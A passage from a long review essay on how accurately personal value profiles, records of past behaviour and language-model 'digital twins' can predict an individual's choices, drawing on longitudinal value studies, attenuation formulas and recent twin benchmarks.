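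Values may still be related to these patterns. Skimina and colleagues expect people who value benevolence highly to be more sensitive to situations that call for it, rather than to be kind on every occasion. Fleeson found something similar for extraversion. People who reacted more strongly to cues in the situation tended to vary more in how extraverted they acted. How much someone's behaviour changes when a friend is in trouble might therefore reflect her values, but her average behaviour would largely hide that change.

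The drawback of if–then patterns is that an assistant would have to observe a user several times in each kind of situation before it could tell a pattern from a coincidence. It might learn within a few months how she responds to requests from her manager, but it is unlikely ever to see her respond to more than a few job offers.

### How stable value scores are over the years

Value traits are far more stable than value states, although questionnaire scores still shift noticeably. Researchers usually measure stability by correlating people's scores on the same value at two different times, which shows whether those who scored higher than others the first time did so again.

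*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) cites average correlations between people's value scores of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.55 over two years among 2,875 Australians. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers 1,599 people in the Netherlands over twelve years. The correlations averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and last.

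The correlation fell only from 0.53 after one year to 0.44 after twelve, which suggests that much of the apparent instability is noise in the scores. If people's values changed steadily and the questionnaire measured them perfectly, the correlation would start near 1 and fall much further over twelve years. If nobody's values changed in the first year, noise alone would explain why the one-year correlation was 0.53 rather than 1, and correcting for that noise would raise the twelve-year correlation to about 0.83. Some people's values surely did change in that year, so the true figure is probably lower than 0.83 but well above 0.44.

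Personality traits were more stable than values in the Australian study, with an average correlation of 0.75. Differences in how the two questionnaires worked may explain part of the gap. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which used other measures, found values nearly as stable as personality traits over three years.

Lake and colleagues also found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it generally was. For achievement, the estimated correlation was 0.90 among people who rated it highly (around the 80th percentile) and 0.33 among those who rated it low (around the 20th). Highly rated values were on average about as stable as traits. Benevolence was an exception, with an estimate for caring of 0.50 at both points. The user's high benevolence score is therefore not especially likely to last, and if she values achievement less than most people do, her achievement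 score may also be out of date within a few years.

Researchers can also measure how stable each person's ranking of values is. In the Dutch study, each person's rankings in 2008 and 2020 correlated at 0.61 on average. The average was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group. These correlations make individual profiles look more stable than they are, because most people rank values similarly. If nearly everyone puts benevolence above power in both years, each person's two rankings will tend to agree even if what set that person apart from others has changed.

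*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a three-year study by Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel, reports a stability of 0.66 for adolescents' whole value profiles but only 0.45 for the distinctive part, which is what remains after removing the typical profile. To tell one person from another, a forecaster has to rely on the distinctive part.

People's values change more slowly as they age, but they keep changing after 25, the age at which some theorists had assumed they stopped. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed data from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 in the same Dutch panel and found that values kept changing until late adulthood.

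### Major life events

Most life events seem to shift values only modestly. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as emigration, university or war. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 63rd percentile.

Even this figure probably overstates the effect of the events. Where the studies recorded only the passing of time, values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations, depending on the group of values. That is at least as much as after emigration (about 0.2) and about as much as after education (0.22 to 0.32). The pooled changes were also positive for all four groups of values, including those on opposite sides of the circle. This suggests that the figures measure the size of changes regardless of direction,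 in which case random fluctuation would inflate them.

However, values can change a lot after extreme events. Conservation values, which include security, rose by 0.94 standard deviations after war or terrorist attacks and by 0.79 after regional economic upheavals. These estimates come from only three and two samples, respectively, but an increase makes sense because people whose safety or income is under threat have reason to care more about security.

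It is hard to show that an event caused a change in values, because people with different values also lead different lives. Petit (2021), in *Individuals’ values over the lifecycle*, addressed this problem using two British studies that followed people for many years. Parents don't normally choose the sex of their first child, so those who have a girl should otherwise resemble those who have a boy. Parents of first-born girls later held more conservative values, as did people who had had cancer. People who had been unemployed became slightly more conservative and much more concerned with others, although unemployment isn't random in the way a child's sex is. Petit derived the values from people's answers about their attitudes, so some of these changes may be in particular opinions rather than broad goals.

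Events at work may change people more than events in private life. Bühler, Orth and colleagues (2023) pooled 44 studies of how life events affect personality traits, life satisfaction and self-esteem. The effects were small, but they were larger and more consistent for events at work than for events in people's love lives. Starting a first job had one of the strongest effects. The analysis did not cover values, so it is only indirect evidence that a demanding new job would change what the user cares about.

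*The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies in which people who had been through more life-changing events showed greater change in their values. Age made little difference once the researchers took those events into account, so young people's values may change faster largely because more happens to them. An assistant with a three-year-old profile of its user has more reason to ask about her values again if she has since divorced, emigrated and changed careers than if little in her life has changed.

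## How accurately could a value profile predict a single choice?

A forecaster with someone's value profile could probably predict about 56 per cent of evenly split choices correctly, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Even if people's values fully determined how they generally behave, the figure would rise only to about 63 per cent. Few studies have tested value profiles against single observed choices, so both figures come from a calculation, and their accuracy depends on its assumptions.

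### How noise weakens the link

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how unreliable measures lower a correlation. For a value and an act, his attenuation formula is:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the act)

The true correlation is between how much a value really matters to people and how strongly they tend to act on it across many occasions. A single act can have low reliability as a measure of that tendency, even if an observer records it without error, because much of what people do depends on the occasion.

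The calculation requires three numbers, and only one, the reliability of the value score, comes directly from data. In the Polish study of everyday acts, Skimina and colleagues found an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.74 for the nineteen values, ranging from 0.52 for personal security to 0.86 for protecting nature. This slightly overestimates reliability, as alphas usually do.

The reliability of 0.20 for a single act is an assumption. It matches the correlation of about 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found between one honesty test and another, but other choices will differ. A weekly routine is more consistent, and a response to an unusual request may be less consistent, so 0.40 and 0.10 are also worth trying.

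The true correlation is the hardest number to estimate. If we assume it is 0.50, one value accounts for a quarter of the lasting differences in how people behave. That is probably too high for most values, because even the sets of ten acts that the Polish researchers picked for their strong links to values had an average correlation of only 0.32 with them.

The square root of 0.74 × 0.20 is 0.38, so with these numbers a perfect true correlation would appear as 0.38, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.19. Feldman and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.20, close to the second figure, between self-enhancement values and lying for a two-cent bonus. This match is somewhat reassuring, though their sample had only 135 people.

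### From a correlation to correct forecasts

Suppose that half of all people say yes to some request, and that a forecaster predicts yes for everyone who scores above the median on the relevant value. The share of correct forecasts is then:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula assumes that each person has a stronger or weaker leaning towards yes on that occasion, that these leanings and the value scores both follow bell curves, and that the half of people with the stronger leanings say yes. It can be explained with a diagram in which the value score and the leaning are two arrows from the centre of a circle, the cosine of the angle between them is *r*, and people are scattered evenly in all directions around the centre. The forecast is wrong only for people in two wedges of the circle, each as wide as the angle between the arrows. At *r* = 0 the arrows are at right angles and the wedges cover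 half the circle, so half the forecasts are wrong. As *r* rises, the angle narrows and the wedges shrink, so fewer forecasts are wrong.

| Reliability of a single act | If the true correlation is 0.50 | If the true correlation is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | *r* = 0.14, 54% correct | *r* = 0.27, 59% correct |
| 0.20 | *r* = 0.19, 56% correct | *r* = 0.38, 63% correct |
| 0.40 | *r* = 0.27, 59% correct | *r* = 0.54, 68% correct |

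The last column gives the prediction ceiling for a single value score, which is the highest accuracy even a perfect model could achieve from that score alone. Predictions are unlikely to reach it, because people's habits, skills and duties also shape how they tend to behave.

The estimated accuracy depends slightly on what *r* describes, but the forecast is weak in every case. If 0.19 were the correlation with the yes-or-no answer itself, rather than with the leaning behind it, accuracy would be about 58 per cent. A common shortcut, half plus half of *r*, gives 60 per cent, but it applies only when both measures are yes-or-no.

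The 56 per cent is also an average over everybody. A forecast of yes would be right about 65 per cent of the time for someone two standard deviations above the mean on the value, but barely more than half the time for the many people near the middle.

### When most people choose the same thing

Accuracy is a misleading measure when most people make the same choice. Suppose nine in ten people accept offers like the user's, and that benevolence correlates at 0.19 with a leaning towards refusing. About 13 per cent of people one standard deviation above average in benevolence would refuse, compared with 7 per cent of people one standard deviation below. The risk of refusal nearly doubles, but the best guess for both groups is still that they will accept, so a forecaster would be right 90 per cent of the time with or without the profile.

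Using the profile anyway would make the forecasts worse. A forecaster who predicted refusal for the most benevolent tenth of people and acceptance for everyone else would be right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent if that tenth were chosen at random. For a choice like this, an assistant should state a probability instead of a yes or no, because only a probability can express what the profile adds.

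Real predictions have the same problem. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model based on government registers identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child and 91 per cent of those who did not. Since only 15 per cent had one, the model was right about 87 per cent of the time overall. Predicting that nobody would have a child would have missed every birth but still been right 85 per cent of the time.

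### What a record of past choices offers

A forecaster who has watched someone make similar choices can predict from those choices instead of from a questionnaire. Under the same assumptions, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single earlier act of the same kind correlates with the next one at 0.20, the average of four earlier acts at 0.32, and the average of ten at 0.38.

The table compares a record alone with a record plus a value score whose true correlation with the person's general tendency is 0.50. The underlying assumption is that the value affects the choice only through that tendency.

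| Earlier acts on record | Record alone | Record and value score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% correct | *r* = 0.19, 56% correct |
| One | *r* = 0.20, 56% correct | *r* = 0.25, 58% correct |
| Four | *r* = 0.32, 60% correct | *r* = 0.33, 61% correct |
| Ten | *r* = 0.38, 62% correct | *r* = 0.38, 62% correct |

The value score is about as useful for prediction as one earlier act. If a forecaster already knows ten earlier acts, adding the score raises the correlation only from 0.378 to 0.383. Those acts already reflect any influence the value has on the person's behaviour, along with the other causes of that behaviour.

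Whether a value score or one earlier act predicts better depends on how consistent the behaviour is. If single acts have a reliability of 0.10, the value score (0.14) predicts better than one earlier act (0.10). At a reliability of 0.40, one earlier act (0.40) predicts much better than the value score (0.27). Compared with a short record of past acts, a profile is therefore most useful for the kinds of behaviour that are hardest to predict by any method.

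Research on past behaviour broadly supports the calculation. *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combined 64 studies in which researchers used people's reports of how often they had done something to predict their intentions or later behaviour. Past behaviour correlated with later behaviour at 0.39 on average. The close match with the 0.38 calculated for ten acts is partly luck, because most of these studies measured past behaviour with a single question about frequency over weeks or months, and people usually reported their later behaviour themselves.

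The correlation was 0.59 for things people do daily or weekly in stable surroundings, but 0.27 for things they do once or twice a year in changing surroundings. Each of these figures comes from only five results, but the difference is large. Intentions, by contrast, predicted both kinds of behaviour about equally well, at 0.52 and 0.55.

In 11 of the 13 studies that checked, past behaviour also predicted later behaviour among people with the same intentions. *Laying the Foundation for Pregnancy Physical Activity Profiling*, a later paper, describes a meta-analysis of health behaviour in which past behaviour was the strongest predictor and accounted for a further 10.9 per cent of the variance after attitudes, intentions and related measures.

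### Why the record helps less in a new situation

A record of past choices loses its advantage when the next choice is unlike them. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students transferring to a new university. One month before and one month after the move, the students reported how often and in what circumstances they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television.

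The students' habits survived the move only where the relevant circumstances stayed the same. For example, students used to reading the newspaper with other people kept doing so if they still had company. In some cases, students who had lost the old cues acted on their current intentions instead. Changes in their intentions alone could not explain why the habits broke down, which suggests that the surroundings had been triggering the behaviour directly.

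This is a problem for a forecaster who relies on habits, but habits still account for much of daily life. The same paper cites a diary study in which people did 47 per cent of their activities almost every day and usually in the same place. A record of past behaviour should predict those activities well. *Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) makes the same distinction, with past behaviour as the main predictor when people have repeated an act in stable surroundings, and intentions as the main predictor when the act is new or the surroundings are unstable.

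The size of the loss depends on how much the old and new situations have in common. Suppose people's tendency to put family first when a manager asks for overtime correlates at 0.50 with their tendency to do so when choosing a job. Ten earlier decisions about overtime would correlate with the job decision at 0.38 × 0.50, or 0.19, the same as the value score. If the two tendencies were less closely correlated, the value score would be the better predictor.

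Values have an advantage over habits here because they are supposed to apply across situations, whereas a habit is tied to one. This advantage exists only if a value matters equally in each situation, for example if benevolence matters as much when a person chooses a job as when they refuse overtime. A forecaster can seldom check this for a choice the person has never faced.

### Where the rest of the variation goes

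Three limits keep the estimate at 56 per cent: people don't behave consistently, values are only one influence on how they tend to behave, and questionnaires measure values imperfectly. The assumptions imply how much each limit lowers the estimate. In the table, 100 per cent represents all the differences between people's choices on one occasion.

| Source of the differences | Share |
|---|---|
| The occasion, including circumstances and chance | 80% |
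| Lasting tendencies unrelated to the value | 15% |
| The value, but missed by the questionnaire | 1.3% |
| The value, as the questionnaire measures it | 3.7% |

Improving the questionnaire would therefore help very little. If it measured the value without error, the correlation would rise from 0.19 to 0.22, and accuracy from 56 to 57 per cent. A description of the user's values drawn from long conversations might be richer than 57 ratings, but if it only measured the same values better, the same limit would apply.

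Some of the 80 per cent may be predictable from other information, such as a person's if–then patterns. Nobody can use stable facts about a person to predict the part that would change even if that person faced exactly the same choice again.

### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can estimate that part by giving people the same choice twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did this with six moral dilemmas in which one person had to die for five others to live. 288 people from Britain and the United States rated, on a seven-point scale, whether somebody should carry out the sacrifice. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make them less likely to remember their first answers.

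The two ratings correlated at 0.66 on average. Almost half of the ratings (49 per cent) changed, but only 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11 per cent moved onto the midpoint or off it. The reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points on a scale that spans six, and their frequency ranged from 8 to 20 per cent depending on the dilemma.

If none of these changes came from people reconsidering their views, a model that perfectly captured someone's stable view would make predictions that correlate at 0.81 (the square root of 0.66) with a single answer from that person. On a dilemma that splits people evenly, those predictions would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Some people no doubt did reconsider. Dilemmas that set two moral concerns against each other might also produce unusually unstable answers, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong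 found similar stability for other measures of moral judgement.

Choices about risk are about as unstable. In an experiment published in 1994 by the economists John Hey and Chris Orme, people chose between the same pairs of gambles on two separate days and switched roughly one time in four. Economists often use pairs that are close in appeal, so people probably switch less when one option is clearly better.

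For consumer choices, the nearest equivalent is asking people to rate a product again. Will Hill and co-workers reported in 1995 that when users of a film recommendation system rated the same films about six weeks apart, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. Purchases are harder to interpret, because a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next may want a change even if her preferences are stable.

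These correlations, 0.66 for moral dilemmas and 0.83 for films, are far higher than the 0.20 assumed for two acts of the same kind on different occasions. The comparison is loose, because hypothetical questions leave out time pressure, money and other people. Still, it suggests that behaviour varies mainly because occasions differ, and less because people respond at random to the same occasion. A forecaster could therefore gain a good deal from knowing the circumstances.

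### Rich data and many models

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether collecting enough facts about a person would reveal those circumstances. It used data from an American study that had followed thousands of children since their birth around the year 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life up to age nine. The teams also received the outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families, and had to predict them for others.

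The six outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. The organizers scored predictions by how much they reduced squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone, on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (perfect prediction). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, so the winning model's predictions could have correctly placed a child's grades above or below the median about 64 per cent of the time.

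More sophisticated methods hardly improved the predictions. The best entries did only slightly better than a formula with four variables. Three of these described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was a measure similar to the outcome, taken at age nine. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The content of the data seems to have mattered more than the teams' methods.

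A much larger test on the same study found even weaker prediction. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Exceptions to these low scores included the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Scales that combined several answers had a higher median score (0.06) than other outcomes (0.02), as one would expect if the peculiarities of individual answers average out.

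The median of 0.03 is close to the 3.7 per cent of variance that a value score would explain under the assumptions above, but the two tasks are very different. The models predicted outcomes six years ahead, and many of those outcomes, such as losing a job, were not choices. A forecaster who questions the user in the week of her decision has an easier task.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term being measured he had worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. The prediction used data from before he was nine, which could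 not have included these events.

For other children, the survey also missed relevant facts or recorded them too crudely. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school every morning while Lola's mother was in trouble, but the survey did not measure such help. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

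The Dutch birth competition shows that one well-chosen question can improve predictions more than a large set of records. The best model based on a survey of about 1,400 people scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that combines the share of actual births a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen. The best register model, which the teams could train on about four million people, scored 0.59. The survey model also had smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same group of people.

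Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A formula using only those intentions scored 0.64. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two models without them, performance dropped substantially. The survey's measures of values and personality could not replace the missing information, at least in a sample of this size.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated a prediction ceiling by simulating the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. The ceiling for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best model scored 0.76, so biological chance explains only part of the error. The rest may come from poor data, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance, such as meeting a new partner.

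### What could raise the estimate

Using several values together should improve prediction, because most acts involve more than one. If the right combination raised the true correlation from 0.50 to 0.60, the observed correlation would be 0.23 and accuracy would be 57 per cent. The correlation was higher for voting in Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen's European data. Nine values together correlated at about 0.28 with the cultural position of the party a person chose, which would place 59 per cent of voters in the correct half. But parties spend years telling voters what they stand for. Most other choices come with less explanation, so values may predict them less well.

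Information about the situation could help more. In Darley and Batson's experiment, hurry correlated with helping at 0.39. By the same formula, knowing how hurried a student was would predict an evenly split choice correctly about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers assigned hurry at random, so it was unrelated to the students' values. Adding a value that correlates with helping at 0.19 would raise the combined correlation to only 0.43, and accuracy to 64 per cent.

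Limiting a forecast to one kind of occasion, such as requests from close friends, can also help indirectly, because people may behave more consistently within it. The reliability of a single act might then be 0.40 instead of 0.20. With a true correlation of 0.50, this would raise accuracy from 56 to 59 per cent. The gain depends on the value being relevant to that kind of occasion.

Values should predict best when a choice sets two of them against each other and little else is at stake. Suppose the user had to choose between two jobs with the same pay, location and security, but one offered more prestige and the other more time with her father. The true correlation between her priorities and her tendency in such choices might then be as high as 0.80. Accuracy would be 60 per cent with an act reliability of 0.20, and 64 per cent with 0.40.

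Her actual offer also involves her rent and her partner's unemployment, so an assistant would have to ask her whether she sees it mainly as a choice between her father and her career. It could then also ask what she intends to do. In the studies that Ouellette and Wood pooled, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.54, which would mean that predictions of an evenly split choice were correct about 68 per cent of the time.

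## How well do language models predict what a particular person will choose?

Language models predict people's survey answers fairly well, but largely because they are good at guessing what most people would answer. They are much worse at predicting how one person differs from the rest. When researchers gave a model hundreds of a person's earlier answers and then asked about unfamiliar topics, the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers was only about 0.20. Predictions are considerably better when the earlier answers cover the same subjects as the new questions. In games played for real money, extra information about the players made no difference to how accurate the predictions were.

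### How researchers build and score a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Building one usually requires no training. The researcher writes a prompt containing the person's record, a question the record doesn't answer, and the permitted answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) includes a complete example. The prompt contains ten facts about the life of a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, her 21 answers to a values questionnaire, and a question about how worried she is about climate change.

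The researchers usually compare the twin's answer with the real person's in two ways. *Accuracy* measures how close the two answers are. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is wrong by one of six steps, so its accuracy is 0.83. For questions with unordered options, accuracy is the share of exact matches. The second measure is the *correlation* between people's answers to a question and their twins' answers.

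Many studies also divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, measured by repeating the same questions some weeks later. A model that captured someone's stable view could predict their answers more accurately than they repeat them, so this consistency isn't a ceiling on accuracy.

Accuracy and correlation can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Four people rate how important it is to help a friend in trouble, from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings.

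| | Real answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the real answers | | 0 | 1 |

The first model is more accurate because its predictions stay close to 6, the average answer, but they don't show who cares more than whom. The second model's predictions are two points too low for everybody, yet they rank the four people perfectly. A charity that wants to know how much people care on average should use the first model, while an assistant would need something like the second to predict whether its user is more likely than other people to turn down a job for her father's sake.

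### Interviews with a thousand Americans

The best-known digital twins are built from long interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their life and views for about two hours, producing roughly 6,500 words per person. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire and played economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

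In the original 2024 analysis, twins built from the interviews matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own answers. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody, which ignores individual differences, scores about 75 per cent on the same measure. Those predictions are right 59.3 per cent of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

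Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of information. For the games, the table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Most common survey answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
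| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions based on demographics and self-descriptions were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This large improvement came entirely from information about the individual. The newer model made little difference. Twins built from interviews alone now reach 87 per cent of people's own consistency, compared with 85 per cent in 2024, although the set of questions has also changed slightly.

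Part of this success comes from the similarity between the inputs and the questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. Even so, participants' interview responses directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, but they are easier than predicting a decision the person has not yet faced.

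### New questions for the same people

Digital twins did much worse when researchers moved further from the original questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The first results resembled Park and colleagues'. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy, or about 88 per cent of people's own consistency.

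Several of the same researchers then invited the participants back. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article and likelihood of applying for a job. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
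|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given the full record were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The full record improved the correlation, but only to 0.20. By the formula used for value scores, a twin with that correlation would place a person in the correct half of the population about 56 per cent of the time, which is no better than the estimate for a single value score and a single act. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.23. Newer models may do better.

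Peng and colleagues point out that the original 2024 study reported a much higher correlation because it compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, one person at a time. A model that gives everyone the average answer can do well on that test, because nearly everyone rates helping a friend above, say, gambling.

### What the twins miss

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how the same twins could seem accurate in one study and inaccurate in the next. They compared the twins with a rule that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the rule's accuracy was 92.6 per cent of people's own consistency, and the twins' was 89.0 per cent. The rule also beat language models in three other datasets. By the usual measure of accuracy, a researcher who already had other people's answers would have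 predicted better with the rule than with the twins.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the average answer to a question is unknown until people have been asked it. A model that can estimate that average has an advantage on new questions. In the 19 new studies, the model's average prediction for a question correlated at 0.77 with people's average answer.

Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person departed from the average. Because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise:

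| Source of the differences between people's answers to a question | Share |
|---|---|
| Noise, which changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |
| A general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people | 6.4% |
| A stable reaction to that particular question | 54.8% |

The twins captured about a tenth of people's stable reactions to particular questions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58 per cent. The twins therefore err mainly because it is hard to infer a person's reaction to a particular question from everything else about her, not because people are unpredictable. A forecaster faces the same difficulty with Mischel and Shoda's if–then patterns.

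The twins did capture a little about how each person differed from the average. Their predictions shared 4.4 per cent of their variance with people's departures from the average, and this fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants at random. The twins did far better on ten questions about support for government policies than on the rest, probably because the records contained more that was relevant to policy.

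### Which information about a person helps most

A person's earlier answers on related subjects improve predictions most. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey, which asks about work, family, spending and use of time. The twins answered 183 questions whose real answers the researchers had withheld. More information about a person improved the predictions, with diminishing returns. A plain list of the person's past answers gave more accurate predictions than a narrative summary of them. The full list gave a best correlation of 0.59, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. The withheld questions came from the same survey as the inputs, which probably explains much of the difference.

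Suchecki and Florès provide the most direct test of a values questionnaire. They used language models to simulate 14,000 people in 28 European countries, giving the models ten facts about each person and that person's answers to 21 questions about values. They then asked each simulated person 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion. The predictions correlated with the real people's answers at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. An ordinary regression using the same information reached 0.44.

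The last column of the next table gives the share of people that a forecaster would place in the correct half of the population, calculated with the same formula.

| Study and method | Information about the person | Correlation | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, language model | Demographics | 0.15 | 55% |
| Peng and colleagues, language model | Over 500 answers on other subjects | 0.20 | 56% |
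| Suchecki and Florès, better language model | Ten facts and 21 value answers | 0.28 | 59% |
| Suchecki and Florès, regression | The same | 0.44 | 64% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, best language model | Other answers from the same survey | 0.59 | 70% |

The studies used different questions, so the table can't show that 21 answers about values are more useful for prediction than 500 answers of other kinds. Suchecki and Florès also asked about attitudes, which are easier to predict from values than behaviour is.

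The comparison between the regression and the language model is more informative, because both used the same information about the same people. The researchers had fitted the regression to other people's answers to the same question, so it contained evidence of how much each fact matters. The language model had to rely on its general training for this. Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap in the Twin-2K-500 data, where a regression explained 15 per cent of people's departures from the average and the twins explained 5 per cent. A person's record can therefore hold much information that a twin does not use. But nobody can fit a regression to a choice that no one else has faced, and few assistants will have data on hundreds of similar people with similar job offers.

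*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses value profiles, which are short written descriptions of what a person cares about, instead of questionnaire scores. One model read a sample of a person's ratings, such as which comments she found toxic, and wrote the profile. The researchers trained a second model to predict ratings from these profiles and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They repeated the test with demographics in place of the profile, and then with the example ratings themselves.

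The example ratings predicted best, followed by the written profiles and then demographics. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where demographics included party affiliation and beat the profiles. The profiles were written from the examples alone, and in the four largest datasets the best ones kept more than 70 per cent of the examples' useful information. Another advantage of a written profile is that the person can read and correct it.

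These results are weaker evidence for broad values than the name "value profile" suggests. One profile said a person had a "high tolerance for offensive language", which is closer to an attitude than to a value and matches the task of rating offensive comments unusually well. Under Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, such a close match should predict well. Individual detail also added little for toxicity and political opinion. Sorensen and colleagues sorted everyone into eight groups with one profile each, and predicted about as well as with a separate profile for each person.

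### Choices with money at stake

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say. Park and colleagues' economic games are an exception, because participants could earn money from their choices. Across the games, they divided a sum with a stranger and decided whether to trust a partner, cooperate with one, or contribute to a common fund.

No kind of information helped the twins here. Their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Twins with survey answers tracked the players' choices less closely than twins with only demographics. The players' own choices two weeks apart differed by an average of 0.21, so part of what the twins failed to predict was stable.

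Park and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the models' tendency to choose whatever earns the most money, which richer information did not correct. They also suggest that interviews may show what people say they value but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a better interview would not solve the problem. The researchers propose adding records of what people do.

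Laboratory tasks give some support to both points. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a benchmark called Psych-201, on which descriptions of a person did not improve an ordinary chat model's predictions of that person's behaviour. They also describe Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. The training improved its predictions for new participants and on new tasks. However, Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for their twins, so a model that predicts behaviour in experiments well may not make good use of a questionnaire record.

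The games also differed from most important decisions because the stakes were small and the partners were strangers, so what someone said about her family in an interview may have had little bearing on how she played. The results are a reason to doubt that accuracy on surveys carries over to behaviour, but they don't show how well a twin would predict a career move.

### Predicting an answer or playing a role

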